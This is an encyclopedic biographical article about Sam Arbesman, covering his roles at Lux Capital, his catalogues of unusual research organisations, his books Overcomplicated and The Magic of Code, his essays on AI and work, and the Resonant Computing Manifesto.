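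He also built up *Lux Recommends*, a regular selection of reading on science and complexity, which the firm absorbed into a larger newsletter, *Securities*, in January 2022. In 2024 he began hosting the Lux Capital podcast *The Orthogonal Bet*. It started as a mini-series and later got its own feed, where Lux Capital lists 70 episodes from 2025 and 2026. His guests have included scientists, novelists, a graphic novelist and the author of a history of *SimCity*. Another guest was Dominic Falcao of Deep Science Ventures, which founds science companies by starting from a problem and has created a PhD programme for scientists who want to do the same.

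### New kinds of research organisation

Falcao's firm is the sort of organisation that Arbesman has been collecting since about 2020. His *Overedge Catalog* lists organisations that do not fit neatly into academia, the non-profit sector or the start-up world. He named it after the pieces of land that some printed maps show extending past their straight borders. He was still updating the catalog in May 2026, and he offers help to anyone founding such an organisation.

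In a January 2022 essay for Lux Capital's *Securities* newsletter, Arbesman argued that people should try other kinds of research organizations besides universities, corporate laboratories and start-ups. He thought these three were only a few of the many possible kinds. He argued that universities give tenure for certain kinds of research and papers, but science also needs people who work across disciplines, spend many years on one project or write software for other researchers.

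He gave further reasons that spring in the Lux Capital podcast episode *Rethinking the science of science funding with Sam Arbesman*. Universities expanded rapidly in the decades after the Second World War and needed many new professors. That period is mostly over, but professors still train large numbers of students. If a professor trains ten PhD students over a career, a field that has stopped growing needs only one of them as a replacement. Researchers also wait longer for their first major grant. Danny Crichton, the host, said the average age for the main grant from the US National Institutes of Health had risen from 38 in 1995 to 42.

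Crichton wondered whether science had become harder, so that people need more training before they can do anything original. Arbesman, who had tried in a 2009 paper to measure how discovery gets harder, partly agreed. But he thought people could often learn a field fairly quickly, and that the apprenticeship system made them wait longer than necessary to do original work.

He was also interested in changing how funders choose projects. Suppose every reviewer gives one proposal five out of ten, while another proposal gets ten from half the reviewers and zero from the rest. Both average five, but some funders might do better to back the second, because an idea that divides experts is more likely to be unusual.

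Arbesman compared the spread of new organisations to evolution. In his optimistic forecast for the next ten years, "a decent fraction" of them would still fail, which would show that people were trying different things and finding out what lasts. He warned against judging them too early or by a single number. A funder who rewards citations, for example, will get highly cited papers that are not necessarily important.

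Four years later, he was less pleased with the variety. In *Why Do Research Institutes Often Look the Same?* (2026), Arbesman wrote that many of the new research organisations seemed "almost interchangeable" in structure. He described this with a term from biology, canalization, which means that organisms with different genes often develop into much the same form.

He blamed this partly on the staff. Researchers who join an unusual institute know that it may close and that their next employer will probably be a university, so they keep publishing in the usual journals, and the institute gradually comes to resemble a university department. Laboratories that take venture capital face different pressure, because their investors eventually need a product and rapid growth. Arbesman, then still at Lux, called this a reasonable part of an investor's job. A single wealthy backer can also lose patience.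 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Interval Research in the 1990s for open-ended work, asked within a few years for "less R and more D", and closed it by 2000. Tax law limits the options further by making founders choose early between a for-profit and a non-profit.

Fast Forward Labs, a machine-learning laboratory, took no venture capital and supported itself by selling quarterly reports. Ink & Switch assembles a team for each project, as a film studio does. To encourage more organisations like these, Arbesman suggested hiring people who do not plan to return to academia, and perhaps creating a new legal form for research companies. He also wanted rich donors to "give money to interesting teams and then walk away".

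The mechanisms are plausible, and the one about staff has a parallel in Arbesman's own career, since he could take unusual jobs more freely once he had given up on a faculty post. But the essay contains no count of how many new institutes have converged, though he could make one from his own catalogue, where entries are already sorted with tags. His advice to donors is also in some tension with the evolutionary argument. Money that nobody can withdraw protects a good institute from an impatient founder like Allen, but it also keeps a bad one going, and Arbesman had hoped to learn from the failures.

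### Results that nobody can follow

Arbesman was writing about the limits of human understanding well before he joined Lux. In a February 2013 Slate essay, *Will Computers Eventually Make Scientific Discoveries We Can't Comprehend*, he said that people miss some discoveries only because there is too much to read. If a program combines two papers that no one person has read, as in Don Swanson's work on fish oil, scientists can easily understand the result once they see it.

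Eureqa, a program that searches data for equations, rediscovered known laws of physics but also produced equations that fitted the data but nobody could really explain. Computers had also proved theorems whose full proofs no single person understood. Steven Strogatz, Arbesman's former adviser, had suggested that such cases might mark an "end of insight" after several centuries in which scientists could explain what they found.

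Arbesman was not very worried. He thought people could trust the proofs, use the results and keep looking for simpler versions. They could also feel *naches*, the Yiddish word for parents' pride in their children, because people had built the machines. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, a later essay about AI scientists, also accepts that breakthroughs may require giving up some understanding, but it raises a danger that Arbesman's essay does not mention. Discoveries could end up in a mass of AI output that no institution can interpret or use.

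*Overcomplicated*, published in 2016, has a more anxious tone than the Slate essay, with good reason. A computer can check every step of a proof that nobody fully follows, but there is no such guarantee that an airline's booking system is correct.

### How systems outgrow their makers

On 8 July 2015, a computer problem grounded United Airlines' planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. Many people suspected a cyberattack. In *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil*, an excerpt from *Overcomplicated*, Arbesman (2016) thought the more likely cause was "a lot of buggy software that no one fully grasped" and predicted more days like it.

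One bad day is weak evidence of a trend. Like a long hitting streak in baseball, it had many chances to happen. Many large companies run fragile software every day, so a few conspicuous failures will sometimes coincide by chance. Showing that failures are becoming more common would require counting them over many years.

The book's explanation of why systems become so hard to understand does not depend on that day. Alexander (2016), in *The Rise of the Kluges*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s review, describes three processes:

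- **Accretion.** Engineers rarely replace a working system. They add features to it and build new layers on top of old ones, often after the people who wrote the old ones have left.
- **Interconnection.** They connect the system to others, so that a fault in one can cause trouble in another.
- **Edge cases.** They write special rules for rare situations. A calendar program has to handle 29 February, which accounts for fewer than one day in a thousand, and then the exception that 1900 was not a leap year, and then the exception to that exception, which made 2000 one.

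Each addition may be sensible, but together they produce what engineers call a kluge, a clumsy assembly of parts that more or less works. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions can be in more than a billion states, too many for anyone to examine one by one.

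Arbesman retells a story from the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, who visited a particle accelerator in Strasbourg in 1977 and asked whether anyone understood the whole machine. A scientist told him that nobody did. Arbesman does not claim that the problem began with computers, but he thinks they have made such machines far more common, because a single program can have millions of lines and people now put software into cars, telephones and financial markets. He calls the resulting web of connected systems the Entanglement.

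His example is a series of deaths in Toyota cars that had apparently accelerated out of control. Alexander compares the case with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which investigators traced to rubber seals, called O-rings, that had lost their flexibility in cold weather. Engineers who know which part failed can redesign it. But in the Toyota case, outside experts examined the cars' software for a lawsuit and concluded that at least some of the deaths came from unpredictable interactions between pieces of it. Testing each piece separately would not reliably reveal such a fault, because each may behave correctly until another puts it in a situation its programmer never considered.

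The cause of the dangerous accelerations in Toyota cars is disputed. In 2011 NASA engineers working for US regulators found no electronic fault that could explain them, and the regulators pointed to sticking pedals, badly fitting floor mats and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. Experts who later testified against Toyota criticised how the company wrote its software, which had thousands of variables that any part of the program could change. On their account, poor programming practice had produced much of the complexity that may have hidden a fault.

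### Thinking like a biologist

People still have to run and repair such a system even if nobody can understand it completely. Arbesman recommends what he calls biological thinking, which means approaching the system as a naturalist approaches an unfamiliar animal. The naturalist records what the animal does, pays attention to oddities, disturbs it a little and watches the response. Over time the animal becomes more predictable, though the naturalist never gets a complete theory of it. A physicist, by contrast, hopes to find one law behind many events, as Newton did when he explained falling stones and the motion of the planets with the same theory of gravity.

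For software, this means treating a glitch as information about how the system really works, as well as something to fix. An engineer might collect a system's failures, look for patterns in them and make small changes to see what happens. Arbesman made the same case to managers in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "Why Technologists Should Think Like Biologists".

In the excerpt, Arbesman writes that people tend to respond to complicated technology either with fear, as in stories about killer machines, or with near-religious awe, as when a huge data centre feels to visitors like a cathedral. He thinks both reactions keep people from looking at the machines properly. He wants people to become comfortable with systems they only partly understand, while remembering that these systems are messy and imperfect.

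Alexander, a historian of mathematics, found the main argument convincing but not the contrast between physicists and biologists. Newton succeeded partly because he admitted he did not know what caused gravity, and followers of Descartes, who had wanted to explain everything, attacked him for it. Carl Linnaeus was a great collector of plants and animals, but he also built a classification meant to include every living thing. Alexander concluded that good science needs both habits, and that engineers should not give up on general theories.

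This is a fair correction, and Arbesman's own career supports it. Like a physicist, he left nearly everything about real cities out of his model of innovation in cities, and the model still produced a useful explanation. He also seems to agree about Linnaeus. On his website, he praises "the Linnaean instinct" as a first step in developing a new field and links to his many catalogues. Biological thinking is most useful as a starting point for studying a system that has no simple theory yet.

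### Outages and bad engineering

Arbesman has since applied the book's argument to new failures in articles for *The Atlantic*. He wrote "Everything Is Overcomplicated" after an internet outage that he thought exposed a gap between how people imagine technology works and how it actually does. A much larger failure followed on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. According to *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024), it affected more than 8.5 million machines, led airlines to cancel nearly 7,000 flights and took down some emergency phone systems. In "What the Microsoft Outage Reveals", which he also discussed on his podcast, Arbesman argued that people discover how fragile their infrastructure is only when it is too late.

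Raghavan and Schneier, who both work on computer security, agreed that the infrastructure is complex and brittle, but they blamed companies for giving up resilience for expediency. Their diagnosis leads to an objection to *Overcomplicated*. If nobody can understand a system, nobody seems responsible when it fails, and a company that cut corners can blame complexity.

Arbesman argues in the book that accepting limits does not mean accepting failures. He warns that the next glitch could hit the power grid, banks or medical equipment, and that such problems "will not go away on their own". He returned to the subject in Lux Capital's *Chaos Chaos on the Wall*, a podcast conversation with Kolton Andrus, who had worked on reliability at Amazon and Netflix. Andrus practises chaos engineering, in which engineers repeatedly cause random faults in a system to test whether it can cope. They discussed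 why companies should plan for resilience from the start of product design, and why engineers need more humility about how their systems are connected. Chaos engineering demands more of engineers, and it is close to biological thinking because they can test how a system behaves without understanding all of it.

That is a good defence of the method, but it does not support the book's stronger claim that certain forces make technology incomprehensible "no matter what we do", which a careless company would want to quote. Even when engineers cannot foresee a failure, they can often limit how far it spreads. CrowdStrike could have sent its update to a small share of its customers' computers first, and stopped when those crashed.

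## The Magic of Code, writing on AI and a new role at Lux

*The Magic of Code*, which PublicAffairs published in June 2025, is much more cheerful than Arbesman's earlier book about technology that even its makers struggle to understand. He explained its purpose that month in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 304*. He thought most people now either distrust computers or know very little about them. He thought the distrust was reasonable but left out the delight he had felt as a child with a Commodore VIC-20, an early Macintosh and *SimCity*.

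He suspected that the delight had lasted because he never worked as a professional software developer. He programs for research and his own projects, nearly always alone. Jim Rutt, the host, had once run a project with 200 technical staff and compared that job to running a railway. The book describes programming as a craft for one person, which is how Arbesman knows it but not how most companies write software.

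Arbesman mainly argues that computing belongs with the liberal arts as much as with engineering. In *The “Why” of Code*, a five-point summary of the book, he calls computation "a kind of universal solvent" because studying it leads to questions about language, biology, art and philosophy.

One example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce shapes that move across the grid and collide, though they specify neither shapes nor movement. Complexity scientists study similarly unexpected behaviour in ant colonies and cities.

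Arbesman also compares open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, to Greek myths. No myth has an official version, and storytellers kept the parts that audiences liked. Programmers did much the same with Unix, an operating system that spread from Bell Labs in many variants. Programs also need people to maintain them, just as myths die out if nobody tells them. Arbesman told Rutt that one or two people, with little thanks, often maintain software that a great many others depend on.

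### Code as spells

Code differs from other writing because a computer can run it. Arbesman calls code "magic made real" because people have imagined for thousands of years that the right words could control the world.

In many stories, a sorcerer who knows a creature's true name can control it. Programmers similarly control information through variables, which are names for pieces of data. Any part of a program can change a global variable, and programmers learn to avoid global variables because they are too powerful. Toyota's critics objected to their use in its cars' software for the same reason.

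Arbesman compares regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text, to the combinations of letters that Kabbalists, the Jewish mystics, hoped would bring a clay golem to life. The string `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}` looks like nonsense, but it finds every date written like 2025-06-10 in a file. The equivalent of a grimoire, or sorcerer's book of spells, is a programming manual or Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

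The last parallel is sacrifice. AI systems work as well as they do because companies trained them on huge amounts of human creative work. Some image generators produced pictures with a blurred watermark from the photo agency Getty. The word "sacrifice" is a little too generous to the companies, since the work they used was other people's. Arbesman told Rutt that AI companies had not thought hard enough about this. But he also thought it was excessive for copyright to last about seventy years after the creator's death, and worried that some lawsuits would do more harm than good. He said he didn't know what the right balance was.

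The comparison best describes the effort involved. Wizards in stories study for years and have to get every word right, and so do programmers. The comparison fits names less well. A true name has power because no other word will do, but a programmer can rename a variable throughout a program without changing how it runs. The variable's scope, meaning which parts of the program can use it, does matter, and Arbesman's summary also mentions scope.

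Comparing code to magic also makes it easy to forget that code runs on physical machines. Arbesman counters this with stories about debugging, the search for errors in a program. In one, a mail server could not send messages more than about 500 miles because a wrong setting made it drop connections after roughly three milliseconds, the time light takes to travel about 560 miles.

Matthew Phillips, a research and development engineer, reviewed the book in the Washington Free Beacon's *Wired In*. He liked Arbesman's curiosity and the odd facts, but thought the book exaggerated the importance of code, above all by comparing code to the creative force in Genesis and programming languages to sacred language, which he called "over-glorifying". The criticism is stronger because Arbesman warned in his previous book that near-religious awe keeps people from looking at machines properly. Arbesman would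 presumably reply that he shows the work behind the magic, and much of *The Magic of Code* does so.

The reviewer for American Scientist (2026) praised The Magic of Code as a way to explain to outsiders why programmers love their work, and thought Arbesman balanced his affection for programming with a clear view of its tedium. The reviewer also highlighted his warning that code can reinforce inequities if only a technical elite controls it.

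### Software as home cooking

Ordinary people used to have their own spells, such as ones for finding lost cattle. Arbesman wants programming to be as widely available, and he points out that it partly is already, because anyone who writes a spreadsheet formula is programming.

His own introduction was HyperCard, a program that came with the Macintosh from the late 1980s. Users made "stacks" of linked cards, rather like a website on a single computer. They could add buttons and, once comfortable, write instructions in a fairly simple language. Arbesman says HyperCard had "low floors and high ceilings", a phrase he attributes to the computer scientist Seymour Papert, meaning that beginners could start easily and experts could still go far. The makers of *Myst*, a best-selling computer game of the 1990s, built its first version in HyperCard. The early web was also easy for beginners, who could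 look at the code behind a page and copy it, but on most modern sites that code is unreadable.

Arbesman thinks AI can again make it easier for beginners to program. His friend Matt Webb, who didn't know the programming language, worked with ChatGPT to make an iPhone app that points towards the centre of the Milky Way. Arbesman expects many more small programs like this, which people make for themselves or their families without intending to start a company. He borrows the novelist Robin Sloan's description of such an app as a home-cooked meal.

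This changes the comparison with magic, because someone who describes an app in plain English and receives a working program is closer to making a wish than to practising the long craft that Arbesman admires. They may never have read the program, so they may not understand it even when it is small and new. Rutt had nearly finished an app this way, and suspected that the code would horrify him when he looked. A hidden fault matters little in an app for sorting recipes, but it could cause harm in one that tracks a relative's medicines, and home-made software has no crowd of other users to find its mistakes.

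### Work, purpose and small repairs

Arbesman avoids large forecasts. In Aleph's *From DNA to Star Trek*, a podcast interview from July 2025, he recalled expecting print to be dying just as his first book came out in 2012. He was more willing to discuss how AI might affect people. His colleague Josh Wolfe considered AI evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Arbesman thought it could be both, like the Industrial Revolution, which grew out of earlier trends but left people struggling to cope for decades.

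Arbesman thought that if AI automated large amounts of work, the biggest change would be to people's sense of purpose. He described an investor, Lawrence Lundy-Bryan, who was proud of his research reports, each of which took 20 or 30 hours. Then an AI tool became able to produce much the same thing in three minutes. When Arbesman praised his writing about this as thoughtful, Lundy-Bryan replied that he was "having a panic attack in public". Arbesman also worried about graduates, who learn their trades in the entry-level jobs that AI may do better. When the host, Michael Eisenberg, asked how to solve that problem, Arbesman said he didn't know.

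He was sympathetic to a universal basic income, which he saw as a stopgap on the way to a society like *Star Trek*'s, where nobody has to work to survive. He acknowledged that there might not yet have been a good experiment with it, but the studies he had seen suggested that recipients did not withdraw from work or the world.

He also warned against defining human beings by whatever AI cannot yet do, because "we're constantly slapped in the face by the next advance". He compared this to the "God of the gaps", a God used to explain only what science has not, whose role shrinks as science advances. He preferred to ask which activities people would want to keep even if a machine could do them. His own answers were learning about the world and being with his family.

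Arbesman wrote an essay on AI, *Tikkun Olam, One Prompt at a Time*, with Sara Wolkenfeld, the chief learning officer of Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. Arc had published it by 4 June 2026, when a blogger quoted it. Arbesman and Wolkenfeld object to presenting AI as the route to a world without disease, poverty or ignorance. They would rather find and remove the most urgent evils, an approach the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, than redesign society as a whole.

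Arbesman and Wolkenfeld find the same preference in Jewish sources. *Tikkun olam*, "fixing the world", originally described changes that early rabbis made to laws that worked badly in practice, though it is now a slogan for social justice. In programmers' terms, the rabbis found edge cases and patched the code. According to a rabbinic saying, people don't have to finish the work, but they may not abandon it. The two find AI exciting because it lets many more people make such repairs, including with home-cooked apps.

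This is sensible advice, but Arbesman's own *Overcomplicated* describes how a long series of individually sensible patches turns a system into a kluge. If millions of people can now patch whatever annoys them, they will create a great deal of software that somebody has to maintain.

The essay is weaker as a forecast. Arbesman and Wolkenfeld write that AI's grand promises are "probably" overhyped, but their evidence is mostly that technology companies have broken promises before. A year earlier, Arbesman had cautioned against betting on what AI will never do. But the essay's advice does not depend on the forecast. They concede that AI may one day solve all of humanity's problems, and small repairs would still be worth making until then.

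Arbesman has said less about AI systems that their makers cannot explain, although the subject closely fits *Overcomplicated*. When Eisenberg asked whether AI would cure cancer, Arbesman said that human brains can hold only so much, so a system without that limit might find regularities in biology that people miss. He gave Rutt a similar example from materials science, in which researchers had shown that a program trained only on older papers could have suggested a material's useful property years before anyone discovered it.

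In the essay, the Rutt interview and his summary of the book, Arbesman does not say what developers should do about models they cannot explain, whether advanced AI could be catastrophic, or, apart from his remarks on copyright, how governments should regulate it.

### The Resonant Computing Manifesto

Arbesman was one of fifteen people who drafted *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2025), which sets out what software should do for its users. The entrepreneur Alex Komoroske organised the group, which also included the designer Maggie Appleton, the writer Clay Shirky and the programmer Simon Willison. They launched the manifesto in early December at a *Wired* event in San Francisco, according to another drafter, Mike Masnick, in his Techdirt article *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*.

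"Resonance" is the drafters' word for the feeling that a well-made place or tool suits one's deeper values. They took the idea from the architect Christopher Alexander, who studied why some buildings make people feel at home and others deaden them. They blame the pursuit of enormous scale for software that hijacks attention. A company that wanted millions of users had to design for the average one, but they believe AI can now adapt software to each person. They ask for five things:

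- people should be the main stewards of their own data;
- software should work only for its user, with no hidden agenda;
- no single company or other body should control the digital spaces people use;
- software should adapt to each person's needs;
- technology should help people connect and cooperate.

The first demand was originally stronger. In the earlier version in Komoroske's message of 22 October 2025, users "must stay in full control" of their data. The later wording reflects that data often concerns several people at once, as a group photograph does.

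The manifesto's signatories include the computer scientist Alan Kay and the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good* (2025), a programmer went through the text line by line and objected that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, conflict with the drafters' own principles. Training one costs tens of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it. Those organisations decide what data and safeguards to use, so software built on such a model does not work only for its user.

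This is the most serious problem with the manifesto, and it also applies to home-cooked apps, since most of them are currently built with big companies' AI tools. In a discussion under his article, Masnick answered that people need personal AI that big companies do not control. That would help, but the five principles do not explain who would pay for it. A reader also asked what would stop companies from making their products worse for users over time. Masnick hoped that employees would use the principles to push back against their employers.

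### A newsletter and its catalogues

Arbesman tries out many of his ideas in *Cabinet of Wonders*, a roughly monthly newsletter that was running by August 2024. In *What is this Cabinet of Wonders?*, he says he is working, "in a stumbling fashion", towards a modern mythology of technology.

Arbesman's 2026 issues have covered a wide range of subjects. In March he used the CIA World Factbook, which had closed, to draw a lesson about the slow work of making sense of history. In July he collected measured fractal dimensions for the British coastline, crumpled paper and the inside of a lung. A fractal dimension describes how thoroughly a rough line or surface fills space. The August issue was about a Nintendo exercise bicycle.

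In May he introduced *Microcosm Industries*, his online catalogue of simulation toys, which are programs such as *SimCity* that let people play with a small artificial world. He describes them as "not quite games and not quite computational models". He hopes to turn the catalogue into a community for people who build the toys, and thinks better data and AI coding tools have made them easier to make than ever.

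A reader replied that these toys teach less than they seem to, because a city game contains its designer's assumptions about cities and a player can learn only what the designer already believed. Arbesman had made a similar point to Eisenberg in 2025, saying that players of *SimCity* have to accept the rules its creator, Will Wright, chose. Arbesman wanted a tool as simple as HyperCard that would let people change the rules or build their own simulations. A player could then test an assumption by removing it and running the simulation again.

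Arbesman argues in the book that computing is a liberal art. His related catalogue, *The Humanistic Computation Project* (Arbesman, 2025), lists books, essays, courses and organisations that connect computing with history and the humanities. He started it in January 2025, five months before the book came out, and calls it a "living syllabus". It includes the story of the 500-mile email and an essay on whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor.

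### From scientist in residence to venture partner

Arbesman was still Lux Capital's scientist in residence when he spoke to Eisenberg in July 2025. By mid-2026 he had become a venture partner, and he continues to give the firm "strategic advice", according to its adviser page. The page doesn't give a date or reason for the change. If he was scientist in residence for nearly eleven years, from a probable start in the second half of 2015, the change came in the first half of 2026 or shortly afterwards.

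Arbesman is a senior fellow at Case Western Reserve University's xLab and an adjunct professor at the university. He has held the fellowship since at least July 2025. The university's staff page still gives his old title at Lux, but he is now a venture partner there, according to both his own website and the firm.
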